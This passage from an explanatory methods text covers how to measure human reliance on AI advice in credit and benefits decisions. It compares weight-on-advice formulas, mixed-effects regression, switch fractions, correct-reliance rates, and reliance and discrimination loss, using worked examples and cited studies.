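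The pattern varies across studies. *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2022) reports that in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* (Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt, 2015), people estimating distances between European capitals discounted advice that was very close to their own estimate as well as advice that was very far from it. Dropping small gaps from data like these would raise the average weight on advice.

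The analyst must also decide whether to count each case equally, to describe the bank's decisions, or each officer equally, to describe its staff. If one officer handles 90 cases with a weight of 0.2 and another handles 10 with a weight of 0.8, the average is 0.26 by case and 0.5 by officer.

Fitting one regression often makes the largest difference. The analyst plots each officer's movement against the gap between the advice and the initial estimate, and finds the straight line through the origin that fits best. Its slope is the pooled weight:

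pooled weight = sum of (gap × movement) / sum of (gap × gap)

This equals an average of the individual weights in which each case counts in proportion to its squared gap, so a case with a gap of $10,000 counts 100 times as much as one with a gap of $1,000. The two methods agree if people give advice the same weight whatever the size of the gap. If the weight varies with the gap, the methods can rank two advisors in opposite orders, as in this invented example with four applications for each advisor.

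| | Gap | Movement towards the AI | Movement towards the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application 1 | $1,000 | $200 | $600 |
| Application 2 | $1,000 | $200 | $600 |
| Application 3 | $1,000 | $200 | $600 |
| Application 4 | $10,000 | $8,000 | $4,000 |
| Average of the four weights | | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Pooled weight | | 0.78 | 0.41 |

The expert has more influence on the typical application, and the AI has more influence on the one large disagreement, which accounts for 97% of the pooled weight. Both results are correct. An auditor who wants to know how officers usually treat a recommendation should average the weights. The pooled weight is more relevant to an auditor concerned about large changes to credit limits, but a handful of cases may determine it. Plotting the weight against the gap shows whether the choice between the two measures matters. The auditor should also set the rules for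 exclusion and truncation before seeing the results, since otherwise it is easy to pick the rules that give the preferred answer.

### People who ignore, adopt or average

The mean weight on advice can be 0.4 even if nobody moves 40% of the way toward the advice.

| | Ignore the advice | Adopt it in full | Move part of the way | Mean weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank A | 0 | 0 | 100, each moving 40% | 0.4 |
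| Bank B | 60 | 40 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Bank C | 35 | 15 | 50, each moving 50% | 0.4 |

Now suppose a data error makes the system recommend $40,000 for an applicant to whom every officer would otherwise have given $10,000. In Bank A, all the officers set a limit of $22,000. In Bank B, 60 officers keep to $10,000 and 40 approve the full $40,000. In Bank C, 35 stay at $10,000, 50 choose $25,000 and 15 approve $40,000. The average limit is $22,000 in all three banks, but no officer in Bank A approves the full $40,000, compared with 40 in Bank B and 15 in Bank C. Bank B could concentrate its training on the 40 officers who adopt the advice in full, while Bank A has no such group.

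Soll and Larrick pointed out in 2009 that real data tend to look like Bank C. In Himmelstein and Budescu's description of this finding, the weights usually form three clusters, at 0, at 1 and in between. Some people choose between their own estimate and the advice, while others average the two. The many zeros pull the mean down, so a low mean does not imply that most people make small adjustments. The spread was similar in Yaniv's first study, with 58% of the weights between 0 and 0.3, 20% around the middle and 22% between 0.7 and 1.

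A larger and more recent analysis, *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ* by Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, combined over 100,000 observations from 49 judge-advisor studies. Averaging, or moving part of the way toward the advice, was the most common response overall, and full adoption was relatively rare. But the studies differed widely, and in some, people ignored the advice more often than they compromised. A bank therefore can't assume a typical mixture of responses and has to count how often each one occurs in its own data.

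Himmelstein and Budescu propose a two-stage statistical model. The first stage estimates the probability that a person declines the advice, adopts it or compromises. The second estimates how far those who compromise move. In Bank C, 15% of officers adopt the advice and 50% compromise, moving halfway on average, so the mean weight is 0.15 + 0.25 = 0.40. If the bank redesigned the screen and the mean rose to 0.50, ten officers might have switched from ignoring the advice to adopting it in full, or the officers who compromise might have started moving 70% of the way. The two-stage model can distinguish these explanations, whereas the mean is 0.50 under both.

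Himmelstein and Budescu applied the model to Logg and colleagues' data, in which people gave more weight to advice labelled as coming from an algorithm. The difference arose in the first stage, where people were more likely to adopt the algorithm's advice outright. Those who compromised did not move noticeably further towards it. This is more worrying for oversight than a small adjustment by everyone, because a person who adopts a wrong recommendation outright takes on its entire error.

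Bank B's mixture could arise because 40 officers adopt every recommendation or because every officer adopts 40% of them. An auditor needs several cases from each officer to tell which. Such comparisons between people seem feasible. In *Assimilation to External Cues*, Rebholz, Röseler and Groß analyzed data from three published experiments with 344 participants in total and found high reliability for individual differences in advice taking. They found no reliability for individual differences in anchoring, the pull of an arbitrary number on a person's estimate.

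### Estimating the weight with a mixed-effects regression

*Mixed-effects regression weights for advice taking and related phenomena of information sampling* (Rebholz, Biella and Hutter, 2024) argues that ratio formulas are simple to calculate but cause several measurement problems and tie researchers to one experimental design. It recommends estimating the weights with a regression that allows for differences between people and between cases.

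The first step is to write the final limit as a weighted average of the advice and the initial limit, plus an error for whatever the average does not explain. Rearranging this gives:

final − initial = weight × (advice − initial) + error

A gap of zero is no longer a problem, because nothing is divided by the gap. A case with no gap adds no information about the weight, and a case with a tiny gap adds very little, so the analyst does not need a cut-off.

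The second step is to let the weight vary:

weight = average weight + officer's deviation + application's deviation

Suppose the average weight is 0.40. One officer tends to follow the system more than colleagues do and has a deviation of +0.25. One application is of a kind that officers prefer to judge for themselves and has a deviation of −0.05. The weight for this officer on this application is 0.40 + 0.25 − 0.05 = 0.60. If the advice is $6,000 above the initial limit, the model predicts that the officer will move $3,600. If the officer moves $4,000, the remaining $400 is error.

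Third, the analyst fits the model to all the cases at once. The software estimates the average weight and how much officers and applications vary around it. It also pulls extreme estimates towards the average when there is little evidence for them. An officer who adopted the advice in both of their two cases gets an estimate somewhat below 1, while one who adopted it in all 200 of their cases gets an estimate close to 1.

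Finally, the analyst can add factors that might change the weight, such as the officer's experience or the label on the advice. If the AI label has a coefficient of 0.12, officers give advice with that label 12 percentage points more weight. The model also does not treat 50 cases from one officer as 50 independent observations. Rebholz and colleagues reanalysed earlier experiments this way and again found that people gave algorithmic advice more weight than human advice.

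Schreiner, Quevedo Pütter and Rebholz (2024) give an example of the output in *Time for an Update*. They asked 297 people how likely 20 psychological hypotheses were to be true, showed them the results of several fictitious studies of each, and asked again. The average weight on the studies was 0.63, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.53 to 0.74. The standard deviation across people was 0.24, so roughly two thirds of them had weights between 0.39 and 0.87. The standard deviation across hypotheses was only 0.05, so in this experiment the weight depended much more on who was judging than on the hypothesis. People who considered themselves expert in a topic gave the studies less weight, although the researchers had chosen hypotheses on which no research existed.

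The 0.63 is the weight only when every other variable in the model equals zero. When Schreiner and colleagues fitted another version that allowed for a curved effect of distance, the figure fell to 0.51, although nobody's behaviour had changed. An analyst can avoid this by reporting the predicted weight for a typical officer and a typical gap.

Regression also helps when people never record an initial estimate, as is common when the advice appears on the same screen as the case. The ratio formula requires independent initial judgments, according to the dissertation on statistical modelling. Without them, researchers can vary the recommendation at random on test files and compare the final limits. If a recommendation that is $1,000 higher leads to limits that are $400 higher on average, the weight is 0.4. This comparison would fail without random variation, because strong applicants receive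 both higher recommendations and higher limits.

The mixed-effects model still gives large gaps more influence than small ones. It also assumes that officers' weights follow a bell curve around the average, which would be badly wrong for Bank B. If the same 40 officers always adopted the advice, their estimated weights would still form a visible cluster near 1, but if every officer adopted some recommendations and ignored others, the error term would absorb much of that pattern. An analyst should therefore plot the individual weights first, and use the two-stage model if they cluster at 0 and 1.

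### A company's AI against a human expert

Liu and Sinchaisri's experiment is a good test of these choices because they report both averaged ratios and a pooled regression for the same data. Their 69 participants played city managers as a university course assignment. They forecast quantities such as the number of applications to a municipal grant programme, received a numerical recommendation, and forecast again. The recommendation was labelled as coming from the organisation's own decision-support system (company AI), an outside assistant (personal AI) or a human expert. The researchers had set all the numbers in advance, so no participant used a live AI system.

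| Source of advice | Pooled regression (95% interval) | Averaged ratios |
|---|---|---|
| Company AI | 0.65 (0.42 to 0.79) | 0.38 |
| Personal AI | 0.55 (0.36 to 0.70) | 0.41 |
| Human expert | 0.55 (0.37 to 0.71) | 0.44 |

The company AI had the most influence according to the pooled regression but the least according to the averaged ratios, which ranked the human expert highest. Exclusion and truncation do not explain the difference. Liu and Sinchaisri recalculated the averages with four different minimum gaps, with and without truncation, and the average stayed between 0.38 and 0.39 for the company AI and between 0.42 and 0.45 for the expert.

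The reversal occurs because the regression weights each forecast by the square of its gap from the advice. On this scale of 0 to 1,000, a forecast 300 away from the advice counts 900 times as much as one 10 away. All three pooled weights are higher than the averages, so participants must have moved a larger share of the way toward the advice when the gap was large, most of all with the company AI. Yaniv found the opposite among knowledgeable participants. One possible reason is that some of the large gaps here followed wild first guesses, which participants were willing to abandon.

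Neither order is well established. Each source has only 138 observations, two per participant, and the intervals around the pooled weights overlap almost entirely. The averaged ratios for the company AI and the expert differ by 0.056 (p = 0.178). If the two sources had equal influence, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 18% of the time.

A bigger sample would not separate the effect of the adviser's label from the effect of the tasks. Every participant saw the company AI in rounds 1 and 2, the personal AI in rounds 3 and 4 and the expert in rounds 5 and 6, always with the same tasks. If the first two tasks were unusually hard, participants would have relied more on any advice they received in those rounds. Logg and colleagues avoided this problem by giving identical advice under different labels. Liu and Sinchaisri state that their comparisons do not identify an effect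 of the label, so the 0.65 is not proof that staff trust a company's AI more than an expert.

In two further rounds, participants saw recommendations from both AI systems. The simple formula does not work here, because the second recommendation also moves the forecast. The regression gave weights of 0.35 to the initial forecast, 0.37 to the company AI and 0.28 to the personal AI. For a participant who starts at 400 and sees 500 from the company AI and 300 from the personal AI, the predicted final forecast is 0.35 × 400 + 0.37 × 500 + 0.28 × 300 = 409. An auditor who didn't know about the personal AI would see the forecast move 9 towards a recommendation 100 away, and would calculate a weight of 0.09 for the company AI instead of 0.37. Staff who privately consult a chatbot could distort a workplace measurement in the same way. Even when both recommendations are recorded, the regression can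 separate their weights only if the two systems disagree often enough.

These weights apply to advice that people have seen. In another part of the experiment, participants had to type a code within a time limit to reveal the personal AI's recommendation. With a ten-second limit, they obtained it in 51% of rounds when the code had four characters and in 30% when it had ten. Twenty participants did not obtain it in any of the ten rounds that required a code. If people who see the advice give it an average weight of 0.41 and 30% see it, the average across everyone is about 0.12. An auditor who excludes the officers who never open the recommendation will overstate its influence on the bank's decisions.

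An organisation can also use a known weight to steer its staff's decisions. Suppose a bank wants an officer to set a limit of $12,000, and knows that the officer will start at $10,000 and move 40% of the way to any recommendation. Under Liu and Sinchaisri's model, the bank should recommend $15,000, because 40% of the $5,000 gap is the $2,000 increase it wants. If the officer may also consult a personal AI, then under the model the bank should shift its recommendation further to offset the answer it expects that AI to give.

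Liu and Sinchaisri tested a crude version of this second idea. When the personal AI's forecast was 40 too high, for example, they set the company AI's forecast 40 too low, so that the errors would cancel for anyone who averaged the two and ignored their own first guess. The average error in the final forecasts was 24.9 with this adjustment and 30.3 without it, but the 95% interval for the difference ran from a reduction of 15.4 to an increase of 4.5. The researchers could make the adjustment only because they knew the right answers. A real bank would not know them, but it could still exaggerate its recommendations, and the officers' weight on advice would look the same. An auditor can check for this by comparing the recommendations the officers saw with the model's original estimates.

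## Measures for yes-or-no decisions: switching, correct reliance and loss

A benefits officer must either pay a claim or stop it. An officer who initially disagrees with a recommendation can switch to it or reject it but can't move partway, so the weight on advice in that case is 1 or 0. Researchers therefore measure the effect of recommendations on yes-or-no decisions by counting cases.

Suppose officers handle 1,000 claims. They record an initial judgment on each, see the system's recommendation to pay or stop, and then decide. A full investigation later establishes the right decision for every claim.

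| Who was right at first | Claims | Officer switches to the AI's answer | Correct final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 600 | 0 | 600 |
| Only the officer | 100 | 30 | 70 |
| Only the AI | 200 | 120 | 120 |
| Neither | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 150 | 790 |

Because there are only two possible answers, an officer and a system that are both wrong have given the same answer. They therefore initially agree on 700 claims and disagree on 300. The example assumes that officers never change an answer that matches the system's.

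### Agreement rate and switch fraction

The agreement rate is the share of final decisions that match the recommendation. Officers agreed with the recommendation from the start in 700 claims and switched to it in another 150, so the rate is 850 out of 1,000, or 85%. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the officer switched to the recommendation, which is 150 out of 300, or 50%. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), a study of how people's illusions about their own competence affect their reliance on AI, defines both measures this way. It also reports accuracy within the initial disagreements, which in this example is 190 out of 300, or 63%.

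Officers who ignored the system would still have agreed with it on 70% of claims. An agreement rate of 85% is therefore a rise of 15 percentage points, which an auditor can calculate only because the officers recorded their initial judgments.

Cases of initial agreement don't show whether the recommendation influenced the officer, because the same record can arise in different ways. An officer who meant to stop a claim, sees "stop" and stops it may have ignored the screen. Another officer may have had doubts and dropped them once the system agreed. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) notes that reliance cannot be inferred in such cases. The recommendation may still have had an effect. In some of the 100 claims where neither the officer nor the system was right, an officer working alone might have taken a second look and found the mistake. To detect such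 an effect, the auditor would have to compare these officers with others who never saw a recommendation.

The counts become more complicated with more than two options. Von Felten and colleagues asked 46 people to decide whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue. If a participant chooses influenza, the AI predicts dengue and the patient has a cold, the participant and the AI disagree but are both wrong. A switch from influenza to dengue raises the switch fraction without making the decision better or worse. An analyst should report such cases separately.

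### The two correct-reliance rates

The switch fraction does not show whether the switches were improvements. Each officer in the next table switches in 150 of the 300 disagreements, so each has a switch fraction of 50% and an agreement rate of 85%.

| Switches to correct advice (out of 200) | Switches to wrong advice (out of 100) | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 85% |
| 120 | 30 | 79% |
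| 100 | 50 | 75% |
| 50 | 100 | 65% |

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, propose two rates that separate these officers:

relative AI reliance = switches to correct advice / cases where only the AI was right at first

relative self-reliance = correct judgments kept / cases where only the person was right at first

In the main example, relative AI reliance is 120/200, or 60%, and relative self-reliance is 70/100, or 70%. Both rates are necessary because an officer who adopts every recommendation scores 100% on relative AI reliance and 0% on relative self-reliance, while an officer who never switches scores the reverse.

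The rates also explain the final accuracy. The officers alone were right on 70% of claims. They gained 60% of the 20% of claims where only the AI was right, and lost 30% of the 10% where only they were right:

70% + (0.6 × 20%) − (0.3 × 10%) = 79%

The officers' final decisions were nine percentage points more accurate than their initial judgments, but one point less accurate than the AI alone, which was right on 80% of claims. They corrected the AI on 70 claims and rejected correct advice on 80. To beat the AI, they would have needed a relative self-reliance above 80% or a relative AI reliance above 65%, with the other rate unchanged.

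Schemmer and colleagues tried the rates on 200 people recruited online, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Participants answered, saw the AI's answer and could then change their own. Half of them also saw highlights on the words that had most affected the AI's answer. The AI was right on 86% of reviews in general, but the researchers chose the 16 reviews in the experiment so that it was right on only half.

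| | Without highlighting | With highlighting |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Relative self-reliance | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Accuracy before advice | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy after advice | 53.9% | 56.3% |

The highlighting seems to have helped people accept correct advice (p = 0.05) without making them noticeably more willing to accept wrong advice (p = 0.54). But the evidence for the first effect is borderline, and neither group's final accuracy was significantly higher than its accuracy without the AI.

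Other explanations have improved one rate but worsened the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), relative AI reliance was between 0.3% and 32.9% higher when the explanation included similar examples than when it only highlighted features of the case. But relative self-reliance was between 1.0% and 24.6% lower than with no explanation. The examples may have made the advice more persuasive, whether or not it was right.

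A combined score can rise even when people get no better at rejecting wrong advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) measured the share of all cases in which people either followed correct advice or rejected wrong advice. Explanations raised this share by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but people rejected wrong advice about equally often without explanations (40.0%) and with them (37.7%). The paper warns against reading the higher score as evidence that explanations helped people tell correct advice from wrong advice.

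### Four figures for over-reliance

Most studies use "over-reliance" to mean following the AI when it is wrong. But they do not all count the same cases or divide by the same total, so the 1,000 claims yield at least four different figures for over-reliance.

| Cases counted | Divided by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations followed, including those the officer already agreed with | All wrong recommendations | 130/200 = 65% |
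| Switches from a right judgment to wrong advice | Cases where only the officer was right | 30/100 = 30% |
| The same switches | All initial disagreements | 30/300 = 10% |
| The same switches | All recommendations | 30/1,000 = 3% |

The 65% follows what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, which ignores the initial judgment and so includes the 100 claims on which the officers would have made the same mistake on their own. The 30% is one minus relative self-reliance. The 10% comes from the formula in Raees and Papangelis's appendix, and the 3% is the simple frequency of the error.

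A supplier that wants to show its system is safe could report 3%, and a critic could report 65%, with both figures calculated correctly. An auditor comparing two systems has to recompute the figures from the counts, because even the 10% and the 3% depend on how often the officers and the system initially disagreed.

### The dispute over appropriate reliance

Researchers commonly say that a person relies on an AI appropriately if they follow it when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) argues that this definition has no proper statistical basis, because it scores each decision by an outcome the person did not know when deciding.

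Suppose 200 of the 300 disagreements in the example involve claimants who are employees with complete records, and the AI is right in 180 of them. The other 100 involve self-employed claimants, and the AI is right in only 20. Nothing else in the files helps to tell good recommendations from bad ones. An officer who knows all this should follow the AI for every employee and ignore it for every self-employed claimant. That officer will be right in 260 of the 300 cases, and no available strategy does better on average.

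Under the common definition, the same officer over-relies in 20 cases and under-relies in 20 others. The officer's relative AI reliance is 90% and relative self-reliance is 80%. An auditor who treats 100% as the target might send this officer for retraining, even though the officer has nothing to learn.

Schemmer and colleagues accept part of this point, saying that people can't detect random errors and that a score of 100% on both rates will probably remain a theoretical goal. They therefore reserve the term "appropriate reliance" for results in which the person with the AI beats both the person alone and the AI alone. The officers in the main example don't meet that standard, because they reach 79% and the AI alone reaches 80%.

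Their hotel experiment nevertheless shows how easily the common definition can mislead. They describe a relative AI reliance of 29.6% as severe under-reliance. But the group without highlighting was right on 55.5% of the reviews before seeing any advice, and the AI was right on 50%. So when the two disagreed, the participant was right more often than the AI. Someone who couldn't tell good advice from bad would have done best by always ignoring the AI, which would have given them a relative AI reliance of zero.

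Guo and colleagues also object that the common definition treats all mistakes alike. Following wrong advice is a serious failure if the AI was very likely to be wrong, but hardly a failure if the AI and the person were about equally likely to be right. They adopt Fok and Weld's distinction between "outcome-graded" reliance, which depends on whether the AI proved right, and "strategy-graded" reliance, which depends on whether the AI was more likely than the person to be right.

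There is still a case for grading decisions by their outcomes. A claimant whose payment stopped because a recommendation led the officer to abandon a correct judgment has a legitimate complaint, even if following the system was reasonable given what the officer knew. Schemmer and colleagues make a similar ethical point when they distinguish a person whom the AI led into an error from one who would have made it anyway. Outcome-graded rates are also much easier to compute, since they require no estimate of what the person could have known.

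The choice of standard can reverse the conclusion. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) suggests another standard, under which people over-rely if they follow the AI in a larger share of cases than it gets right. Here is what four standards imply about the same officers.

| Standard | Figures compared | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional view | 130 wrong recommendations followed, 80 correct ones rejected | Mostly over-reliance |
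| Schemmer and colleagues | 30 switches to wrong advice, 80 correct recommendations rejected | Mostly under-reliance |
| Schoeffer and colleagues | Agreement rate of 85%, AI accuracy of 80% | Over-reliance |
| Guo and colleagues | Switch fraction of 50%, best strategy's 67% | Under-reliance |

### Reliance loss and discrimination loss

Guo and colleagues compare what people did with what a perfectly rational person would have done given the same information. The example of the two kinds of claimant illustrates the five steps of their method.

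1. The reliance level is the share of disagreements in which the person goes with the AI. It equals the switch fraction when the same person gives the initial judgment, so here it is 50%.
2. The rational baseline is the better of two fixed rules, always following the AI or always following the initial judgment. Here it is 80%.
3. The rational benchmark is the best average result from choosing case by case. Following the AI on employees and the officer on the self-employed gives 600 + 180 + 80 = 860 correct decisions, or 86%. This strategy follows the AI in 200 of the 300 disagreements, so the appropriate reliance level is 67%.
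4. The mis-reliant benchmark is the best result for someone with the officers' actual reliance level. Such a person would follow the AI on 150 employees and get 135 right, keep the initial judgment on the other 50 employees and get 5 right, and keep it on the self-employed and get 80 right. With the 600 claims where both were right, this makes 820, or 82%.
5. The officers' actual accuracy is 79%.

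The officers lost the four points between 86% and 82% by following the AI too rarely (the reliance loss) and the three points between 82% and 79% by following it on the wrong claims (the discrimination loss). Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the gap between the benchmark and the baseline, which is six points here, so they would report 67% and 50%. These add up to more than 100% because the officers did worse than the baseline.

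Reliance loss and discrimination loss call for different remedies. Telling officers how accurate the system is overall may be enough if most of the loss is reliance loss, but if most of it is discrimination loss, they need to know which kinds of claim the system gets wrong. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that a remedy aimed at one loss will probably affect the other too.

The method can also use the harm caused by errors in place of accuracy. If stopping an honest claim does five times as much harm as paying a fraudulent one, then under the benchmark people should follow some "stop" recommendations less often, even when those recommendations are more likely right than wrong.

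### What the benchmark requires

To compute these losses, the auditor needs the right answer, the initial judgment, the recommendation and the final decision for every case. The auditor also needs to know what information the officer had and, hardest of all, how often the AI and the officer are each right in cases with the same information. These rates are easy to calculate when there are only two kinds of claimant, but if every file contains different letters and bank statements, the auditor has no matching cases from which to calculate them.

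Guo and colleagues address this by calculating an upper and a lower bound. For the upper bound, they treat every case as unique and let the rational person learn from the data which answer was right. For the lower bound, they group similar cases and use data left out of the calculation to check that the groups are not too fine. The results for the 1,000 claims depend heavily on the grouping.

| What the rational person can tell apart | Benchmark | Best at a 50% reliance level | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
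|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | 75% | 5 points | −4 points |
| Employees and the self-employed | 86% | 82% | 4 points | 3 points |
| Every case | 90% | 85% | 5 points | 6 points |

If the rational person can tell every case apart, the benchmark is 90%, because that person follows whichever of the two was right and errs only on the 100 claims where both were wrong. This again amounts to grading by hindsight. If the rational person can tell nothing apart, the discrimination loss is negative, which should be impossible. A negative loss means that the real officers did better than the supposed optimum for their reliance level, so they must have used information that the grouping left out.

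An auditor should therefore report both bounds and give little weight to a discrimination loss that appears only under the upper bound. Guo and colleagues used the upper bound for the main results of their reanalyses, though they report that grouped data supported the same conclusions.

Those reanalyses covered three earlier experiments. In a 2019 study by Lai and Tan, people judged hotel reviews with help from an AI that was much better at the task than they were. The benchmark was barely higher than the AI's own accuracy, so even a rational participant would have gained little by combining their own judgment with the AI's. The experiment could show whether people deferred to the AI, but it was poorly suited to showing whether people and the AI together could beat the AI alone.

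In a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues, people answered questions from a law school admission test with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Together, they did better than either did alone, but adding explanations brought no further improvement, and the researchers suspected that explanations had caused over-reliance. Guo and colleagues agree that participants followed the AI more often than the benchmark rate. However, nearly all the loss came from misjudging which of the AI's answers to accept, rather than from following the AI too often, so urging participants to trust it less would not have helped much.

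In the third experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues, people predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some predicted before they saw the AI's prediction, and others saw it from the start. The original analysis found no clear difference in accuracy between the groups. In the reanalysis, people who predicted first had a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss. This fits Koehler and Beauregard's warning that asking for an initial judgment may change how people use advice.

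Guo and colleagues' framework covers only decisions where the final answer is either the person's or the AI's. They leave for future work an extension to numerical estimates, where people often compromise between the two.

### When nobody records an initial judgment

Schoeffer and colleagues prefer to study decisions in which people see the recommendation together with the case, partly because people who commit to an answer first may cling to it. Without an initial judgment, an auditor can't compute the switch fraction or the two correct-reliance rates. But with a reference standard, the auditor can work out from three percentages how often people correctly followed or overrode the AI.

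In the example, the AI is right on 80% of claims, the final decisions are right on 79%, and the agreement rate is 85%. Officers therefore followed a correct recommendation in (80 + 79 + 85 − 100) / 2 = 72% of claims. By subtraction, they followed wrong recommendations in 13% of claims, overrode correct ones in 8% and overrode wrong ones in 7%. This calculation works only when there are two possible answers, since otherwise someone who overrides a wrong recommendation may still be wrong.

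The same arithmetic limits what an auditor can learn from an agreement rate. If the auditor knows only that the AI is right on 80% of claims and that officers agree with it on 85%, the officers' accuracy could be anywhere from 65%, if every override was a mistake, to 95%, if every override was correct. But a low enough agreement rate does show that people override the AI too often. If the AI is right 90% of the time, people who follow it in fewer than 80% of cases will be less accurate than the AI, even if they override every one of its mistakes.

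Schoeffer and colleagues also show why accuracy alone is not enough. In their example, an AI is right 70% of the time, and people follow its advice in a random half of cases, which makes their own accuracy 50%. One explanation reduces the share of advice they follow to 30% and another increases it to 90%, and both raise their accuracy to 60%. With the first explanation, people follow the AI only when it is right, but they still reject much good advice. With the second, they follow nearly all of its advice, and every override is a mistake. If the AI got worse, the second group's accuracy would fall much more.

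Like the agreement rate, none of these figures measures influence.

### Correcting influence for chance

Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, offer a framework that uses all eight combinations of initial judgment, recommendation and final decision, each of which can be right or wrong. They criticise the switch fraction and the two correct-reliance rates for using only part of the data. In the example, relative self-reliance is calculated from 100 claims, so its 95% margin of error is about nine percentage points, compared with 2.5 for final accuracy.

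They therefore divide most counts by all recommendations. Their "deference strength" is 150/1,000, or 15%. They note that other researchers call this the switch fraction, but the switch fraction as defined here is 50%, so a reader has to check which total an author used. Dividing by the larger total gives a more precise figure, but the result also depends on how often officers disagree with the recommendations. A deference strength of 15% could come from officers who rarely disagree but nearly always give way when they do, or from officers who often disagree but seldom give way.

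Their influence index is more useful. It measures how much agreement with the AI rises between the initial and final decisions, after correcting for chance agreement. If the officers and the system each choose "stop" for half the claims, they would agree on 50% by chance. An initial agreement of 70% is 0.4 of the way from 50% to perfect agreement, and a final agreement of 85% is 0.7 of the way. The influence index is the difference, 0.3.

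Campagner and colleagues applied the framework to four diagnostic studies with 330 clinicians and over 15,000 decisions. In each study, the clinicians gave an initial diagnosis, saw the AI's and then gave a final one. The odds ratio in the table is the odds of a correct diagnosis after the advice divided by the odds before it, so a value above 1 is an improvement.

| Study | Agreement rate | Influence index | Odds ratio | Appropriate influence |
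|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spinal X-rays | 72% | 0.27 | 2.00 | −0.22 |
| Knee MRI scans | 71% | 0.00 | 1.06 | −0.59 |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 79% | 0.18 | 1.61 | 0.04 |
| Endoscopy videos | 81% | 0.13 | 1.21 | −0.05 |

Clinicians agreed with the AI about equally often in the X-ray and MRI studies, but it influenced them considerably in the X-ray study and hardly at all in the MRI study. The MRI radiologists were right on 79% of scans on their own, and the simulated AI was right on 80%. The radiologists changed their diagnosis to match the AI's in only 3% of cases, and rejected correct advice much more often than they adopted it. The X-ray result is less certain because it comes from seven orthopaedists who each looked at 12 images.

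The last column, "appropriate influence", is harder to defend. It is supposed to show how far people's reliance is better than chance, yet it is negative for the X-ray study, where the AI helped most. One likely reason is that when the clinician and the AI initially agree and are both right, the measure counts the case as appropriate reliance only if the clinician's confidence rises. A specialist who is right and certain throughout therefore lowers the score. With identical decisions in the 1,000 claims, the underlying share of appropriate reliance would be 19% if the officers' confidence never changed, but 54% if it rose in half of the cases where both were right and fell in half of those where both were wrong.

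Campagner and colleagues also object that Guo and colleagues' appropriate reliance level leaves out the rejection of wrong advice. This seems mistaken, because when a person and the AI disagree, not following the AI means rejecting its advice, and following it on the wrong cases counts as discrimination loss.

### How researchers use these measures

Raees and Papangelis's review suggests that the field has not settled on a standard. Ten of its 22 studies took the traditional view, ten used the approach of Schemmer and colleagues, and two used an earlier framework by Cabitza and colleagues that also distinguishes eight combinations. Sixteen studies reported accuracy and 13 reported over-reliance, but only eight reported under-reliance separately. If a study reports only over-reliance, any change that discourages people from following the AI will look like an improvement.

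The studies' results also conflict on how to improve reliance. Raees and Papangelis count seven studies with a positive effect, five with a negative effect and six with no explicit effect. The different measures could explain some of this conflict, since a change that makes people more sceptical would reduce both over-reliance and relative AI reliance.

Twenty of the studies recruited lay people or crowd workers, and seven used a simulated AI. Most measured reliance in one-off interactions. A benefits officer who has used a system for a year has seen some of its mistakes and may know which claims it handles badly, so the officer's discrimination loss could be much smaller than a newcomer's.

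All these measures also assume that a recommendation is either right or wrong. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) points out that a language model's output can be partly correct or a matter of opinion. A model might correctly advise an officer to stop a claim but give one true reason and one invented one. If the officer stops the claim and copies both reasons into the decision letter, the case counts as a success in relative AI reliance. An auditor could instead score each factual statement, using the officer's own draft as the initial judgment, but would need a reference standard for every statement.

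## Designing the comparison that shows what the recommendation caused

Once a benefits officer has seen a fraud score, nobody can observe what the officer would have decided without it. Measuring the score's influence therefore requires a stand-in for that decision.

| Design | Stand-in for the decision without the AI |
|---|---|
| Judge first, then revise | The same person's initial judgment on the same case |
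| Random assignment | Decisions on other cases that chance alone sent to the group without the AI |
| Repeated judgment after a gap | The same person's decision on the same case, weeks earlier or later |
| Varied advice | Decisions on the same file with a different recommendation, or none |
| Score cut-off | Decisions on cases whose scores fell just short of triggering the recommendation |

### Judging first and revising afterwards

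The judge-advisor design gives a comparison for every case, so a researcher can see which decisions changed and in which direction. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, cites a laboratory study in which people changed their predictions in 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. The 7% is a share of all cases, so it isn't comparable with a switch fraction.

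Some people would have changed their answer without the recommendation. An officer who looks at a file again may notice a bank statement they had missed. To measure how often this happens, a researcher can add a control group that judges every claim twice without seeing a recommendation. The system still computes one for each claim. Here is an invented result for 1,000 claims in each group.

| | Recommendation shown before the second judgment | Recommendation hidden |
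|---|---|---|
| Claims where the officer and the system disagreed at first | 300 | 300 |
| Of these, claims where they agreed in the end | 150 | 36 |
| Claims where they agreed at first | 700 | 700 |
| Of these, claims where they disagreed in the end | 7 | 21 |
| Final agreement rate | 84.3% | 71.5% |

Without the control group, the researcher would credit the recommendations with raising agreement from 70% to 84.3%, or 14.3 percentage points. But agreement rose by 1.5 points among officers who reconsidered without seeing a recommendation, so the recommendations account for 12.8 points. The switch fraction of 50% also overstates their influence, because officers who saw no recommendation still moved to the system's answer in 12% of disagreements. If the system is usually right, we should expect some movement toward its answers, since a second look corrects some mistakes.

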